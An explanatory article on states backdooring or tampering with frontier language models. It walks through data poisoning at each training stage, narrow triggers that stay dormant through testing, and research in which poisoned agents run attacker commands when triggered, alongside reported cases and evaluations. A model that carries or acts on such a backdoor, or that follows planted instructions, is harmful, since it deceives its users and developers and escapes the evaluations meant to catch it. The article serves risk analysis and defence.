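# Backdooring and tampering with frontier AI models by states, and how to prevent it

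## What is tampering with an AI model?

Tampering with an AI model means changing what the model does, either secretly or without authority. The models here are large language models, which take in and produce text, and which companies run as chat assistants, coding tools and agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer). Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. A tamperer might want to make a rival country's best model worse at its work, slant its answers on politics, or have it write insecure software for one particular customer. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider states the most likely culprits in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They reason that states have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, while criminals have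 little to gain from tampering compared with theft or ransomware.

Tampering usually targets the model's weights. A 2026 Microsoft post about its research on detecting tampered models divides a language model into the weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into answers. Programmers write the code, but a training procedure sets the weights. It runs text through the model in large batches and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Tricking a finished model with a cleverly worded request doesn't count as tampering here, because the weights and the code stay unchanged and the next user gets the same model.

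### From web text to a running service

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a model through every stage of its development. One exception is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the training data, code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) from every stage. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, while a frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions. But its training stages follow the usual order, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists much the same sequence for a newer open model.

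The Olmo team started with text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Automatic filters cut the 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion by removing spam, pages of unsuitable length and pages not in English. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team then added academic PDFs, which made up nearly 14% of the final mix, and code that programmers had shared on GitHub, which made up about 7%.

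Someone outside the developer could already interfere at this stage, because anyone can publish a web page or a code repository. Security researchers use the term data poisoning for placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A poisoner on the open web needs no access to the developer, but cannot control whether the material survives the filters or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. An insider could alter the stored data directly or weaken the filters. Suppliers of data or tools could also interfere. The Olmo team, for example, took the code and some of the maths pages in its training data from collections that other groups had prepared, and used Google's Gemma 3 models to pick out PDFs that contained personal information.

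The next stage is pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the team trained the 32-billion-weight model on 5.5 trillion tokens. "Midtraining" followed, using data with a higher share of maths, code and instructions. The team did two parallel midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each and merged the results, then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. All this took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An intruder or employee with access to that cluster could change the training code, the data on its way in, or a saved checkpoint.

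Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, which took about nine days for Olmo 3. The model first learned to imitate chosen examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and then went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Most developers keep their post-training data private, so tampering with it usually requires an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text because they worry more about outsiders than about their own staff. Banerjee points out in an earlier essay that poison from the web, by contrast, enters at the very start of training, so post-training has several chances to remove it.

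The last step is deployment, when the developer copies the finished weights onto servers. There the code runs them for customers, usually under standing instructions that customers don't see. At two bytes per number, the Olmo 3 weights would take up about 64 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. An attacker who could write to the servers could replace those files with weights trained somewhere else. Banerjee singles out this swap because it bypasses every precaution the developer took with the training data. The same attacker could also change the standing instructions or the surrounding code. Olmo 3 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and change them. A user who gets a copy from a third party therefore has to trust that third party as well as the Allen Institute.

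### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Tampering with an AI model is an attack on its integrity, which in information security means freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. Defenders also protect confidentiality, so that outsiders can't read the weights, the training data or the customers' conversations, and availability, so that the system stays running.

Someone who tampers with an AI model changes what it does but leaves it with its owner. Customers keep using the model, and the tampering does damage because they trust it. Stealing a copy of the model's weights, by contrast, breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the owner's model works.

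Guarding against theft covers only part of the problem. Strict limits on who can access the weights help prevent both theft and tampering, but a company could keep its weights perfectly secure and still have trained them on poisoned web pages. Tampering also matters when the weights are public, as with Olmo 3, because people who build on them still need to know that nobody has altered them.

Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets less attention than confidentiality or availability. Companies lose revenue and customers when their services go down, so they have a commercial incentive to maintain availability. Confidentiality at least has a detailed framework from RAND, a US research organisation, on protecting weights from theft. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no equivalent for integrity when they wrote.

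Under the phrase "secret or unauthorised", a change to a model can be tampering if it meets either condition. A chief executive with the authority to order a training run might secretly use it to make the model quietly favour the chief executive's own interests. Banerjee and Aarne count this as an attack on integrity. A developer that openly retrains its model to be more cautious has not tampered with it, even if its customers dislike the result.

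### Sabotage and subversion

Tampering can serve two purposes, sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. Subversion makes a model serve the attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne rate sabotage as relatively easy to detect, because developers constantly measure performance. Banerjee is slightly less confident in a separate essay, because some attacks could hurt a model in real use without lowering its scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and a developer who does see a drop may struggle to find the cause. Olmo 3's training record gives some support to the second concern. Ettinger and colleagues lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to stability problems, and an unreliable cluster stretched another stage over several days. Developers could mistake sabotage for ordinary engineering problems like these.

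Subversion comes in three kinds in Banerjee and Aarne's scheme, each harder to detect than the one before.

- **Systematic bias** is a slant that runs through the model's answers generally, for instance in favour of one government. They call it straightforward to detect, since an evaluator only has to ask a lot of questions on politically sensitive topics. Removing it is harder, and so is agreeing on what a neutral answer would look like.
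- **A backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition is the trigger; it can be a particular phrase, or some feature of the situation the model is working in. Backdoors are more difficult to detect because they can lie dormant through testing. They are also already feasible.
- **A secret loyalty**, in their usage, is a lasting disposition to scheme for a particular actor across many situations, with no trigger needed. They consider it the most severe threat in the long term and the hardest to detect, though they judged in 2026 that models were not yet capable enough to carry it off.

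This ranking depends largely on how often the behaviour appears. If a biased model gives a visibly slanted answer to one political question in ten, an evaluator who asks fifty such questions has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, ten thousand random tests would have about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger never occurs outside the attacker's target, the chance is zero however many tests the developer runs. A bias confined to a single obscure topic would also be much harder to find than the term "systematic bias" suggests.

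Suppose a state wants to get into one organisation's computer systems, and the organisation's programmers use a commercial coding model. The state arranges for the model to learn a backdoor. The model writes ordinary code for every other customer, but when something in the files shows that it is working on the target's software, it writes code that does the job but contains a security flaw the state can later exploit. The model developer's test results look normal because the tests don't involve the target's files. Finding one of these flaws wouldn't prove tampering, since honest programmers and untampered models also introduce security flaws by accident.

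Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a more ambitious version, in which Chinese intelligence makes a coding model write flawed code for American software in general. Banerjee doubts that version. A trigger that broad would go off often, quite plausibly during the developer's own tests before release. A narrow trigger is easier to hide but reaches fewer victims. A simple backdoor is therefore more plausible against chosen targets, a limit that may matter little to an intelligence service.

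### Why weights are harder to inspect than software

States and criminals have put backdoors into ordinary software for decades, and defenders have developed ways to find them. These methods rely on a program being a set of instructions that people can read. A reviewer can compare a new version with the previous one line by line and ask what each change is for. This is laborious, and reviewers miss things, but a malicious instruction has to be somewhere in the text. The code that accompanies a model can be inspected in the same way, and Microsoft recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence for it.

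A backdoored model has in effect learned a rule ("under this condition, do that"), but a reviewer can't read that rule in the weights. It is a pattern spread across billions of numbers that also encode the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry. Comparing two checkpoints doesn't help much either, because legitimate training also changes the weights at every step. The reviewer would see a vast number of small differences and couldn't tell by eye which ones mattered.

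Crude edits to a model's weights can be detected. Setting a block of weights to zero leaves zeros that a developer can find. Adding random noise makes the model abruptly worse at predicting text, which stands out against the measurements that developers record with each checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider such direct edits a lesser threat than poisoned data, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the comparison. A developer can also take a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and use it to detect a later swap. A hash doesn't help if the model learned the backdoor in training, because the fingerprint is then taken from the tampered model.

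### Why one compromised model matters more than it used to

The stakes depend on how many people and institutions rely on the same few models. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item from December 2026 that relays Bloomberg. In summer 2026, CTV News carried OpenAI's statement that its models reached more than two million businesses. Governments are customers too. Banerjee and Aarne cite Ernst & Young research in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

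The concentration is easiest to see in software. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers run between May and July by the toolmaker JetBrains, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. A single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, was used by 39% of developers worldwide, up from 18% in January, and by 47% in the United States. These figures are best taken as an upper limit on the share of developers one tampered model could reach at a given moment, because companies offer several models and replace them every few months.

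The share of the world's code that these tools write is less certain. Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reports that AI writes 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest figure it cites comes from a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

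Google adds that its engineers approve the AI-written code, and this kind of review is the obvious place to catch a planted flaw. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that review became the bottleneck when firms adopted coding agents. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. These findings show reviewers doing their job, and are no evidence that planted flaws would get past them. But they do mean that human review is in short supply, which puts firms under pressure to do less of it.

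Developers also use models to build other models. Ettinger and colleagues included model-written examples in the post-training data for Olmo 3, and AI companies use their own coding models in their engineering. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its defects on to its successors this way.

Repairing the damage from a backdoor can also take a lot of work. Their report opens with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which the developer discovers the backdoor nine months after releasing the model. By then the model has written a large part of the country's new software, and no one can tell which code is sound, so banks and government agencies end up rewriting years of work.

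## Has a state ever tampered with an AI model?

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that a state has tampered with a frontier model. The closest cases are an intern accused of disrupting his employer's training runs, an unconfirmed claim that text written by one person backdoored a Chinese model, and reports that some Chinese models write less secure code for certain customers.

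TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, ran the widest search for backdoors. Its researchers developed detectors and ran them on models from public repositories, and by January 2026 they had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed AI system. This is useful evidence about open-weight models, but it covers much less of the frontier, because the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their weights private. The detectors can also miss backdoors.

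Some attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malware to model repositories. The malware runs when someone loads the file and compromises the user's computer, but it doesn't alter what the model has learned. Spammers have come closer to tampering in the sense used here by trying to shift what Gmail's spam filter treats as unwanted mail. They do it for money, which is a small exception to Banerjee and Aarne's view that criminals have little to gain from tampering. But a spam filter is a far simpler target than a frontier language model.

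### The ByteDance intern

The clearest public case of alleged interference with a model's training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company had confirmed dismissing an intern who "maliciously interfered" with training. In a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance said the interference took place in a research project run by its commercial technology team.

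ByteDance then sued the intern, a doctoral student, alleging that he tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) called it unusual for a company to sue an intern, and for so large a sum. The claims about the intern's conduct and motive are one side's allegations in a lawsuit.

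If ByteDance's account is right, this was sabotage by an insider with a personal grievance. Nothing in the account points to a state, and the company maintains that its official projects were unaffected. But an intelligence service could recruit someone with the same access. The alleged tampering took place over two months, and ByteDance dismissed the insider in August, so it may have taken the company some time to work out that a person was causing the trouble.

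### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening. Their one example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who they say backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Pliny is well known for jailbreaks, which are requests worded so that a model ignores its safety rules.

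Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote about a public repository where he had collected jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a request that alluded to this work got DeepSeek's R1 to drop its safety rules, apparently without any live web search. Figueroa concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository and called the result a real case of data poisoning. He also noted that the timing fitted a prediction, made in an online discussion the previous July, that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

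The weak point is the step from R1's answers to R1's training data. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not the data, so Figueroa couldn't look. DeepSeek may well have trained on the repository, since developers collect public code in bulk. Even so, there are at least two other ways to explain what R1 did:

- R1 could have picked up from news stories and social media what Pliny is known for, and then played along. That would require training data that mentions Pliny, but no poison.
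- R1's safety rules may have been so weak that all sorts of requests got past them.

There is decent evidence for the second explanation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it reported that an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when it used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models it tested. If an ordinary jailbreak works that often, one more successful jailbreak is very weak evidence about what was in the training data.

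Figueroa and Pliny do not report making the same request with an invented person's name in place of Pliny's, or trying it on a model whose training data was older than the repository. Either test would have been a useful control.

Live search is another possible explanation in cases like this. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* covered a similar claim by Pliny the Liberator about Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By Pliny's account, that attempt worked because the model's search tool fetched text that Pliny had put online months earlier. The model's weights didn't change, so it doesn't count as tampering here, although some observers called it poisoning at the time. Figueroa and Pliny say that search played no part with R1. If so, the other two innocent explanations remain.

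So the R1 backdoor is possible but unproven, and I would not rest a claim that attacks are "already happening" on it.

Even if confirmed, the case would involve one person acting alone. The tampering would have loosened R1's safety rules for anyone who knew what to ask, but common jailbreaks already do that, so it would be of little use to an intelligence service.

### Less secure code for some customers

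Writing insecure code looks more like what a state might want a model to do. In *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, Arghire (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. When the application was for a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees cite a related finding by independent researchers that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

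From outside, a backdoor of this kind would look like a coding model doing worse work for particular customers, but ordinary training could produce the same pattern. Training a model to be evasive about certain political subjects may unintentionally make it worse at other work whenever those subjects come up. Or the training data may associate American defence contractors with certain kinds of software, such as older systems written in languages where security flaws are common. The model could also have learned hostility towards the US military from ordinary web text.

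The small size of the effect is modest evidence that it was an accident. If 30 of every 100 programs normally contained a serious flaw, a 19% increase would bring that to about 36. An attacker would get six extra flawed programs, without knowing which six or what was wrong with them. A deliberate backdoor would be more useful if it reliably inserted one kind of flaw that the attacker already knew how to exploit. But a small effect doesn't rule out intent. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional opening scenario, Chinese operatives deliberately keep the rate of flaws within the normal range for AI-written code.

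More testing could narrow down the cause. A plot against the United States would be less likely if the code also got worse for French or Indian defence contractors, and more likely if nearly all the extra flaws were of one unusual type. For a company choosing a coding model, the flaws are a problem whatever the cause.

### What US government tests of Chinese models found

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

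Any attacker could exploit a weakness like this, so it is unlikely to be a backdoor that only Beijing can use. A later model from another Chinese developer also did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model in each situation with the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to keep refining its attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models. This looks more like uneven investment in security across companies than a common policy of leaving models exposed.

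The political results are the best public evidence of a state's influence on models' answers. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and about 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the slant.

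This is tampering only if it is secret or unauthorised. Chinese rules openly require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the developers train their own models to comply, so the training is authorised and the general policy is not secret. It would be tampering if a government had a developer add a slant that neither of them disclosed, but the test scores can't distinguish that from open censorship.

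These evaluations also do little to examine whether a state has tampered with a model. The benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment measure capability, resistance to hijacking and refusal of dangerous requests, but none tests for a hidden trigger. CAISI also ran downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warns that the developer's online service, whose weights it didn't test, might give different results.

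One of the House committees' five headline findings is that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The headline findings do not include a claim that Beijing has planted a backdoor. The House Homeland Security Committee also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so US officials may know of evidence that the public doesn't.

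### Why a state might do it

States have secretly altered other countries' technology before. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Triton, discovered in 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and the US government later linked it to a Russian state research institute.

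The SolarWinds operation is a closer match for tampering with an AI model. Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into updates for a network-management product made by SolarWinds, an American software company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the service then broke into a much smaller number of chosen targets. The operation ran for about nine months before FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered it in December 2020. A backdoored coding model would similarly let a spy agency compromise one supplier, reach a great many customers and attack only a few of them.

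Military uses of AI increase what a state could gain from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous drone that works normally in tests but fails to engage any target carrying a certain visual marker. They also report that the potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A country that is behind in AI also has a reason to slow down the leader. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated that the United States tends to lead China by about eight months.

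### Why a state might hold back

The risk of getting caught is an obvious deterrent, because a state found tampering with an American company's model could face diplomatic fallout and retaliation. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the House select committee in April 2026, called the methods China could use to steal and subvert American AI "inherently escalatory". Banerjee and Aarne add that even rich intelligence services have only a limited stock of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and may not want to use one on a lower-priority target.

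They also thought outright sabotage was unlikely at the time, because the United States and China were not yet in an urgent race and AI was not yet essential to developing weapons. Both reasons are now weaker. The House Homeland Security Committee describes America as racing to build "Super Intelligence", and it cites an AI developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) can build complete cyber exploits on its own. In a CAISI evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was even better at developing exploits than Zhipu's GLM-5.2. These abilities give states a reason to sabotage models that they did not have when the models were only chatbots.

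Copying a rival's model, however, is easier than tampering with it. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This takes accounts with the rival company, while tampering might take months of access to its internal systems. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported a joint warning by the NSA and two other US agencies that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, had extracted billions of tokens this way since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The NSA calls these campaigns "industrial-scale". A developer that distills a rival's model also wants that model to stay good, since damaging it would spoil the answers being copied.

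A state can also get its own companies' models into foreign products without breaking into anything. Bot Mutiny cites the House committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI.

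If the Chinese government wanted a backdoor in American software, pressuring one of these developers before a release would be much easier than penetrating OpenAI. But it would put a valuable export business at risk, because exposure of a single backdoor could drive foreign customers away from every Chinese model. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep examining it for years, and the developer can't recall those copies.

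### How much the silence is worth

The lack of confirmed cases could mean that no state has tampered with an AI model, or that any successful operation has stayed hidden. It is stronger evidence that no state has done so if the public would be likely to hear about a real case.

Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that some state has tampered with a frontier model. If four in five such operations would have become public by now, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 5%. If only one in ten would have, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. The 20% is invented, but the comparison shows that the disagreement is about how likely such operations are to become public.

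The public learns of tampering only if someone notices that a model is behaving oddly, works out that a person caused it, and discloses it. If each step had an even chance of happening once the previous one had, only one case in eight would become public. Two cases suggest that companies are slow to volunteer awkward facts about how they train their models, though neither involved a company hiding a backdoor. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but didn't confirm it until October, after rumours had reached the Chinese press. Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model became public only because an independent developer identified it.

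There are reasons to give more weight to the lack of publicly known cases. Stuxnet, Triton and SolarWinds all came to light eventually, because the malware had effects that victims could investigate. A backdoor that a state used would also leave traces, such as flawed code and the break-ins it enabled. Some American officials would also have a strong incentive to publicise a Chinese backdoor. When CAISI released its DeepSeek results, the US commerce secretary said they showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A proven backdoor would have supported that claim far better than benchmark scores did, although intelligence agencies might prefer to keep such a discovery secret to protect their sources.

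The lack of public reports is fairly good evidence against crude or widespread tampering, which would probably have lowered test scores or harmed many customers by now, but it is weak evidence against a narrow backdoor aimed at one organisation. It is weaker still if the attacker has never used the backdoor. Outsiders may also have little time to discover tampering in a closed model, because once the company withdraws the model, only the company can check the weights.

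## Can an outsider plant a backdoor through public data?

In experiments, researchers have planted backdoors in small language models by mixing a little poisoned text into web data and training the models on it from scratch. Some of the models then went through ordinary post-training, and the backdoors still worked. Nobody has publicly done this to a frontier model, and the experiments give different estimates of how much poisoned text it would take.

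### How outsiders' text gets into a training set

Outsiders can plant malicious data in web-scale training sets because nobody can read billions of pages before training on them. Most early research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could actually change that data.

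Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets, mostly images with captions, that existed only as lists of web addresses. Anyone training on one had to download the items, perhaps years later, and by then some of the domains had expired and were for sale. Whoever bought a domain could choose what later users downloaded from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. They didn't poison any data, and they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

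This vulnerability is easy to fix. If the maker of a dataset publishes a hash of every item, users can tell when an item has changed, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added such checks after the researchers contacted them. But a hash doesn't help if the text was already poisoned when the maker collected it. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when someone copies the site stays in that copy.

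Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. To see which effects of poisoning would outlast post-training, they trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. Three of the four effects lasted. Models still produced gibberish or disclosed their private instructions in response to a trigger, and they still showed a general preference for one product or false fact over another. The fourth effect, a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers, did not survive post-training.

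For an outsider, 0.1% of the training data is a lot of text to plant. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Altering 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore affect about 0.004% of the documents, although developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training. The amount of text needed also grows with the dataset, and 0.1% of Olmo 3's pre-training run would be 5.5 billion tokens. If poison had to make up a fixed share of the data, the size of frontier training runs would offer some protection.

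### A backdoor from 250 documents

Model size offers very little protection against a simple backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, usually about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents was 100, 250 or 500, regardless of model size.

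One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 implanted it in models of every size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

The hidden behaviour was modest, with the model producing gibberish when the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it straight after pre-training. They reported how improbable the output became on average across 300 test prompts, not an attack success rate. A state might use such a backdoor to make a model useless on certain documents. That would be a nuisance, but it would be obvious to anybody who saw the output and wouldn't give a spy access to a network.

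They also resumed the pre-training of an open model with 6.9 billion weights, adding a trigger that switched it from English to German. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The number also mattered much more than the share when they poisoned post-training data so that a trigger unlocked harmful answers. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold barely changed the result. An outsider would struggle to reach post-training data, though, and the researchers didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

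### A backdoor in an agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it from pretraining to the finished agent. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then post-trained each model on clean data, using the same three steps as Olmo 3, to turn it into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

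When triggered, the backdoored agent writes a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that program at any time, so an intelligence service could use the backdoor to get into the user's computer.

Hu and colleagues used two kinds of trigger. A natural trigger is ordinary text that already occurs on the target's computers, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything more once the model is in use. A planted trigger is a rare string that the attacker has to get the agent to read. The table shows the attack success rate after post-training, averaged over three training runs. "One in 32" means that the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

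| Model size | Natural trigger, single attempt | Natural trigger, one in 32 | Planted trigger, single attempt | Planted trigger, one in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The researchers emphasise the 32-attempt figures because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an organisation whose programmers use the agent all day. But repeating a request helps the attacker less than the 1.8% success rate per attempt suggests. If every request with the planted trigger had that same chance of success, about 44% of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes must cluster in a few requests.

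The natural trigger's much higher rate (92.7% against 10.5%) may be partly due to the tasks, which differed between the two tests. Users in the natural-trigger test asked the agent to set something up, which often involves downloading and running a script. The requests in the planted-trigger test were unrelated chores such as searching through files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

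Without a trigger, the backdoor almost never activated. The poisoned agents wrote the malicious command in 0.0% of their answers to a standard set of 300 command-line requests. When Hu and colleagues removed the planted trigger from its test requests, the rate was at most 0.06% of single attempts. They report no such check for the natural trigger, so it is less clear how often that backdoor activates outside its target. Models trained without poison never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present.

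Benchmark scores did not help detect the poisoning either. The poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five general tests after pre-training, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent.

### Why there is no single threshold

Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs covering all three model sizes. After post-training, the success rate was 0%, even with 32 attempts, so the combined results do not support the claim that 250 documents are enough to hijack an agent.

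Part of the explanation is that the two experiments used documents of different lengths. Documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while those in the agent experiment averaged about 200, so 250 of the long documents contain about as much text as 2,100 of the short ones.

The behaviour being planted probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor that produces gibberish could survive post-training when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. In the same experiments, the backdoor for harmful answers failed at 0.1%, a hundred times that dose. An agent has to learn an exact command and then use it in a format first introduced in post-training, which seems much harder than producing gibberish.

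The experiments also differed in what they varied. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the dataset grew, which separates the effect of their number from the effect of their share. In the main agent experiment, all three models were trained on the same amount of text, including the same number of poisoned documents (roughly 500,000), so the results fit either explanation equally well. For a dataset as large as Olmo 3's, an attacker would still need about 500,000 documents if the number is what matters, but about 27 million if it is the share.

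A few smaller runs could in principle have settled whether the number or the share of planted documents matters. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the planted trigger into datasets that grew with the models. The rate of success in at least one of 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither explanation accounts for a peak in the middle. But each figure comes from a single run, and chance strongly affects these results. At the full dose, three runs of the middle model scored from 0.3% to 9.4% on the same test.

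### Are larger models easier to poison?

Banerjee and Aarne write that models become easier to backdoor as they grow, and cite two studies. Neither quite establishes it.

One is the 250-document study, where the larger models needed as many documents as the small ones. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks still get easier with scale, because a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to put the same number of documents. That argument is about opportunity, and would hold even if large and small models were equally susceptible.

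The other is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), which further trained 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on small poisoned datasets. Larger models picked up harmful answers and a political slant more quickly. They also tended to be more susceptible to a backdoor that made models write insecure code, but that trend wasn't statistically significant. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, the larger versions were less susceptible. Leaving Gemma 2 out makes the backdoor trend significant in nearly every comparison, but excluding a family after seeing its results is a weak basis for a general rule. The poison also made up at least 0.5% of the data, far more than an outsider could expect to get into a web-scale dataset.

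Earlier evidence was mixed too. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended mistakes as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment in the same paper, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was the least affected.

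The agent experiment shows the clearest rise in vulnerability with model size. But all three models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. The trend could come from model size, the amount of clean text per weight, or both. Olmo 3's larger model had about 172 tokens per weight in pre-training, close to the figure for the smallest and least vulnerable agent. If that ratio affects how well a backdoor lasts, a real model could be harder to poison than its size alone would suggest.

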